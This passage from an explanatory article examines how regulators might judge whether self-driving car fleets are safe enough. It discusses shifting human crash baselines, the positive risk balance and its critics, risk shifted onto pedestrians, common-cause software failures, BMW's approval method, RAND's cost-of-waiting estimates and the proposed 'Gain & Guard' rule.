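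Each additional winter scenario adds less confidence. With 200 summer scenarios, confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 rises from 84 per cent with no winter evidence to about 90 per cent with 1,000 winter scenarios, and then levels off. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work the case where software and conditions change together, although a growing taxi service may well update its cars' software and enter new cities in the same year.

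### When the reference changes

Human driving changes too. Kalra and Paddock call it "a moving target" because the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely thanks to better vehicles. NHTSA reports that the rate was 1.08 in 2014, reached 1.38 in 2021 after deaths rose during the pandemic, and fell to 1.10 by 2025.

A self-driving fleet with a steady 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles would have been safer than the average driver in 2021 but more dangerous in 2025, because the average driver's death rate fell.

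Automatic emergency braking is one reason to expect further improvement, because more human drivers will have it as older cars leave the road. Twenty car makers had fitted it to at least 95 per cent of their vehicles by the end of 2023, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report.

Improvements can also arrive later than planned. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a stricter braking standard with a deadline of September 2029. On 24 November 2026 it proposed a delay to September 2031 (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026) because tests showed that current systems perform poorly at high speeds and in low light. The extension is still only a proposal, although Land Line's *NHTSA* article describes it as already decided. Car makers are challenging the standard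 in court and say it is practically impossible to meet with available technology.

The standard alone would not change the baseline much. Potter cites NHTSA's estimate that it would prevent 362 deaths a year, about 1 per cent of the 2025 total. Changes in drinking, speeding and seat-belt use could easily have a larger effect.

With a fixed baseline, a developer knows the target years in advance, and an authority can compare successive versions with the same number, which prevents drift. But the number becomes too lenient if human driving improves. A baseline that follows human driving avoids this, though it becomes more lenient when people drive worse, as they did in 2021. An authority could combine the two by updating the baseline every few years but never loosening it.

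Self-driving cars can also change the human baseline they are compared with. In the earlier example, impaired drivers covered a tenth of all miles and raised the human average to 1.9 crashes per million miles. Suppose self-driving cars with a rate of 1.5 replace half of that impaired driving. The rate across all traffic falls from 1.9 to about 1.48, but the average for the remaining human drivers also falls, to 1.47. The self-driving cars now look slightly worse than the human average, although they have made the roads safer. To measure their effect, an authority would have to estimate how the people they replaced would have driven.

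## What a comparison of totals leaves out

Comparing crash rates shows whether a fleet causes less harm in total than the drivers it replaces. Engineers call a lower total a positive risk balance, and the German ethics commission made it a condition for approving automated vehicles. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that the German car industry in particular has since used it as its guide to acceptable safety.

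The argument for relying on it has three premises:

1. An analyst can add up harm of different kinds, and to different people, to get a single total.
2. This total is what matters morally.
3. An authority should therefore allow any system that lowers it.

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, accept that a positive risk balance is necessary but deny that it is enough.

### Adding up different kinds of harm

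People usually state a positive risk balance as a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven cars, according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). The paper suggests that a fuller version should also include major and minor injuries, and perhaps property damage. An analyst who combines these harms must decide how many injuries count as much as one death.

Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths and 200 serious injuries over a certain distance, while a self-driving fleet causes 8 deaths and 240 serious injuries over the same distance. The fleet prevents two deaths but adds 40 serious injuries, so it reduces total harm only if one death counts for more than 20 serious injuries, and crash data cannot determine how much a death should count.

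There is no need to choose weights for different severities if the fleet reduces harm at every level. Waymo's figures show this for injuries, though deaths are still too rare to judge. A regulator could avoid choosing weights by requiring an improvement at every level, but would then have to reject a fleet that saved many lives while causing a few more broken arms.

### Who bears the risk

Keating (2018) contrasts two views of risk in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* On the first, society should minimise the combined cost of preventing accidents and suffering them, regardless of who bears it. On the second, morality is about how people should treat one another, so risks should be judged by what people owe each other. On this second view, a gain for car passengers doesn't automatically cancel out a loss for pedestrians, because they are different people.

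The invented figures below show how the two views can lead to different conclusions. The fleet avoids other cars very well but often fails to detect pedestrians in the dark.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Self-driving fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 70 | 35 | −50% |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Cyclists | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | −25% |

Koopman and Widen cite a similar example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians die. They argue that the public is unlikely to accept such a transfer of risk, especially onto children, road workers, disabled people or other vulnerable people. A 2020 expert report for the European Commission went further and recommended that no category of road user face more risk, even if total harm falls.

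Because most people both walk and ride in cars, one can defend comparing totals, but only as far as the same people share the gains and the losses. Someone who does as much of each as the average person is 25 per cent safer with this fleet, and might well choose it. But a person who never travels by car faces 50 per cent more risk and gets no benefit in return.

A ban on any increase in risk for any group also needs a list of groups. If the list is long enough, almost every new system will make at least one group on it slightly less safe. An authority would have to decide in advance which groups to protect and how large an increase would violate the ban.

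### Crashes that an attentive person would avoid

Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that reduces pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Under their reasonable-driver test, the company behind the fleet would be liable for each of these deaths. The example comes from a 2022 recall in which Tesla had to change software that did not always bring its cars to a complete stop.

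Banning this fleet would be strange, since ten times as many pedestrians would die without it. But the remaining deaths are easy to prevent, and a company would have no good excuse for leaving the fault in place. The example is therefore a better argument for making the company fix the software than for keeping its cars off the road.

Koopman and Widen also want a company to pass two comparisons with ordinary drivers, one for at-fault crashes and one for all crashes, so that it cannot leave crashes out of its record by blaming someone else.

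### When the total is only a forecast

Nobody knows a fleet's death rate until it has driven hundreds of millions of miles, so the authority has to rely on a forecast. Forecasts often treat crashes as independent events. This is roughly true of human drivers, but every car in a fleet may run the same software, so a faulty update could cause many of them to make the same mistake on the same day. Koopman and Widen also mention overloaded mobile networks and power cuts that disable traffic lights, either of which could affect hundreds of cars at once.

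Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a certain area. A fleet that replaces them normally kills 50, but about once in ten years a bad update kills another 600 before the company can withdraw it. The long-run average is

50 + 600 ÷ 10 = 110 deaths per year

which is worse than the human drivers' record. Yet if the chance of a bad update is 10 per cent each year, the fleet has a 59 per cent chance of avoiding one for its first five years, and during that time it would appear twice as safe as people.

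Accepted safety standards are meant to catch such problems before they appear in the record. The standards Koopman and Widen recommend, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, require developers to account for failures that share a cause.

Koopman and Widen describe what can happen without this discipline. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had tracking defects and was not designed for pedestrians crossing outside official crossings, and Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking. The test driver was not watching the road, but investigators also found serious deficiencies in Uber's safety culture. The industry then revised its standard for road testing. When Koopman and Widen wrote their paper, no company that was still operating said publicly that it followed the revised standard.

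If a company neglects a safety standard, there is one less reason to trust the forecast of its fleet's death rate, although following the standard does not prove that a car is safe. If an authority knew the future death rate for certain, it would have much less reason to ask which standards the company had followed.

### Positive risk balance and absence of unreasonable risk

Vehicle regulators mostly define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), which describes Waymo's approach, uses the ISO 26262 definition, under which a risk is unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The paper adds that the law requires vehicles on American roads to be free of such risk.

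Under the standards they cite, a developer shows that there is no unreasonable risk by setting one or more acceptance criteria and meeting a target for each. That wording allows a positive risk balance to be the only criterion, in which case a fleet with a lower total has no unreasonable risk by definition. It also allows a positive risk balance to be one of several criteria, in which case a fleet with a lower total can still fail one of the others.

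Favarò and colleagues' framework fits better with using several criteria. It distinguishes hazards that arise from the system's design, from its driving behaviour and from the running of the service. The criteria for driving behaviour account for the potential severity of harm and the car's role in a conflict, and they apply at more than one level of aggregation. A later Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), also sets out several criteria for judging a software release, covering both performance and process.

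Others have conflated the two ideas. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that an influential car-industry white paper defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but seems to aim for a positive risk balance, without clearly connecting the two. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN Regulation No. 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 also rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, yet use human driving as the baseline. The EU regulation gives accident statistics as an example of a criterion, and the review finds it unclear how a developer should deal with anything those statistics omit.

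According to Koopman and Widen, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, usually judges one feature at a time and orders a recall if that feature is unreasonably dangerous. Several factors are relevant, including how useful the product is, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether a better design is feasible. A good overall record did not prevent the stop-sign recall. NHTSA would have to expand its approach greatly to ban a whole vehicle because its overall crash rate was worse than that of human drivers.

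People also accept some risks that fail a comparison of totals. Motorcycles are legal, although they are far more dangerous per mile than cars. A lower total is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a risk to count as reasonable, but a robotaxi that raised the total would be hard to justify.

### How BMW puts the balance into practice

BMW has developed a method for achieving a positive risk balance before a car goes on sale. The method borrows its structure from European drug approval, where companies also have limited data and must weigh good effects against bad ones. The manufacturer defines the problem, sets objectives, compares the consequences of using and not using the system, and states the uncertainties. The authority then decides how much risk to tolerate. BMW's worked example is an imaginary system that drives on German motorways at up to 130 km/h and cannot change lanes.

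1. **Concept.** Engineers calculate how far people drive, on average, between collisions of a given severity. They use several years of data and set the target two standard deviations above the average, because the figures vary. For fatal motorway collisions, the distance ranged from 591 to 782 million km between 2015 and 2019.
2. **Development.** They divide the target among driving scenarios, so that the system may have only so many crashes per hour in, say, lane-change conflicts. They check progress with simulations and road tests.
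3. **Sign-off.** They test the finished system against these requirements and simulate traffic with and without it. They then weight the results by how often each type of conflict appears in accident statistics.
4. **After launch.** They monitor cars in service for crashes and dangerous situations. Dangerous situations provide data sooner, but nobody fully understands how they relate to crashes.

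The simulated system reduced crashes by 31.8 per cent overall. The risk fell by 57.3 per cent when another car cut in, but by only 11.5 per cent at motorway entrances. It rose in a few scenarios, typically when the system reached its limits and braked to a stop in its lane because the driver had not taken over. The system was no better, or slightly worse, when it approached the end of a traffic jam or a person crossing the motorway on foot, although collisions with pedestrians were less severe.

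Calculating the total scenario by scenario lets engineers find these weak points and work on them before launch. But the decision about the balance still depends on the total, so a large drop in rear-end crashes can offset an increase in other crashes.

BMW's baseline also includes crashes at speeds the system never reaches. If a person crashes at 180 km/h, the system gets credit because it would not have driven that fast. This is correct as a prediction of total harm, but a speed limiter could prevent the same crash with a person driving.

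Koopman and Widen call a similar problem a "risk subsidy". Suppose ordinary cars have 10 deaths over a given distance and new cars with automatic emergency braking have 7. Turning on self-driving software in the new cars raises their deaths to 9. The software appears 10 per cent safer than ordinary cars, although it makes the new cars 29 per cent more dangerous. Whether a lower total justifies deployment therefore depends on the alternative. An authority that could get the braking without the software should compare the 9 deaths with 7, not 10.

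### The cost of waiting

Requiring anything beyond a lower death total can lead to more deaths. If an authority rejects the fleet in the earlier table, 35 more car occupants and 10 fewer pedestrians die each year. The authority must be able to justify the extra deaths to the occupants' families as well. The present distribution of risk deserves no special protection, since nobody chose it for its fairness. The authority could tell the company to improve its pedestrian detection first, but if that took two years, 50 more people would die in the meantime.

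The best-known calculation of the lives lost by waiting is RAND's 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, by Kalra and Groves. They compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer, under varying assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Andrew Miller's newsletter article *Ten Times Safer* (Changing Lanes, 2026) reports their finding that early release saves more lives over thirty years. In some of RAND's scenarios, the difference was more than half a million lives.

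A simple example shows what such a result depends on. Suppose 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year. Cars that are 10 per cent safer do a fifth of the driving for ten years, which saves

40,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 800 lives per year

or 8,000 in total. Later, cars that are 90 per cent safer do half of the driving and save 18,000 lives a year. If early experience brings the better cars forward by a year, early release saves 26,000 lives. If early crashes turn the public against the technology and delay the better cars by a year, early release costs 10,000 lives overall. A delay of just over five months is enough to cancel the initial benefit.

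Critics of totals think such a backlash is likely. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts that after each dramatic crash people will ask whether a human driver would have done better. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that individual stories easily overwhelm net statistics. Cruise, for example, had to suspend its driverless service after one crash in San Francisco in October 2023. But Waymo's service kept growing, so one company's failure doesn't necessarily delay the whole industry.

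Releasing cars that are slightly safer than human drivers also differs ethically from releasing cars that are not yet as safe. Koopman and Widen point out that a utilitarian could defend even an early increase in deaths if it led to much safer cars later. Today's road users would then bear extra risk for the benefit of future ones. Under RAND's 10 per cent policy, they would bear no extra risk on average, as long as the company really can show that its cars are 10 per cent safer.

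### Ten times safer, and never worse anywhere

Some proposals keep the total but add conditions. In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation founded by people who had lost relatives in crashes or seen them seriously injured, proposed the "Gain & Guard Rule". Under Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always*, a company must meet two conditions before full commercial deployment:

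- **Gain:** rates of deaths, injuries and crashes are at least ten times lower than for human drivers, on average across all approved operating domains and weighted by exposure.
- **Guard:** none of these rates is higher than the human rate in any single domain.

The Guard condition prevents a company from offsetting dangerous driving in, say, one district at night with excellent results on motorways. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, the organisation's policy counsel, Marco Conner, argues that merely matching human drivers would mean accepting the harm the technology should remove. He wants the factor of ten to rise eventually to 100, which would be closer to the safety of airlines.

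The proposal addresses RAND's objection with five stages of approval. Cars that are only two or four times safer than human drivers could still run in supervised pilot projects. These pilots would prevent some of the deaths that waiting would allow, though fewer than full deployment would.

Miller, who contributed to the proposal and endorses it, says that Waymo already meets the tenfold standard. Waymo's published figures don't support this for every measure. Its cars have 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which makes them 20 times safer by that measure, but 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, which makes them only 5.6 times safer. In the IIHS study, they were about three times safer when all reportable crashes were counted. Under the rule as written, Waymo would have to stay at a pilot stage until it reduced the more common crashes further.

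### Whether the data could verify the rule

For deaths, the data are far too sparse. A tenth of the American death rate is 0.11 per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need about 2.7 billion miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet that was exactly ten times safer would average three deaths over that distance, so it would almost always fail this test.

The Guard condition requires separate evidence for each domain. At the national death rate, that again means about 273 million miles without a death in each domain, so all of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 would be just about enough for one domain.

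Miller recognises the problem and argues that it gets harder as the cars get safer, because deaths become rarer. It does get harder to measure a fleet's own death rate precisely. But it gets easier to show that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, because a large difference takes fewer miles to prove than a small one.

Injury crashes are common enough to compare in large domains. Using Waymo's benchmark of 3.9 per million miles for human drivers, a fleet could show that it was no worse with about 800,000 miles and no injury crashes, or a few million miles and one or two. The comparison is still difficult in small domains. If one mile in a thousand is driven on icy streets at night, a fleet with 270 million miles has only 270,000 in those conditions. At the same benchmark rate, human drivers would average about one injury crash over that distance and have a 35 per cent chance of none.

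Testing many domains also produces false alarms. Suppose a fleet is twice as safe as human drivers in each of 20 domains, and human drivers would have four injury crashes in each over the same distance. The fleet would average two injury crashes per domain, but there is a 66 per cent chance that it would have five or more in at least one. An authority that simply compared the counts in each domain would probably reject a fleet that was safer in all of them.

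Miller suggests that states agree on a common list of domains and a minimum amount of data for each before any results come in. He would judge individual domains by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations, but not deaths. Families for Safe Streets already proposes penalties for persistent violations, such as passing stopped school buses, even when nobody gets hurt. An authority can count violations quickly, but nobody has shown how well they predict deaths. The authority would also need a policy for domains with too little data, and keeping them at the supervised stage would be safer than assuming they pass.

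Even a perfectly measured Guard condition would miss some of the transfers of risk that Koopman and Widen worry about, because it applies to domains rather than groups of people. In the earlier table, pedestrian deaths could rise by half within one domain while that domain's total fell. The proposal partly closes this gap by requiring companies to show that their cars detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device. Testers can check this on a track before anyone is hurt. Checking it against crash records would take much longer, since Waymo's 50 million driverless miles in the IIHS study included only three crashes with cyclists.
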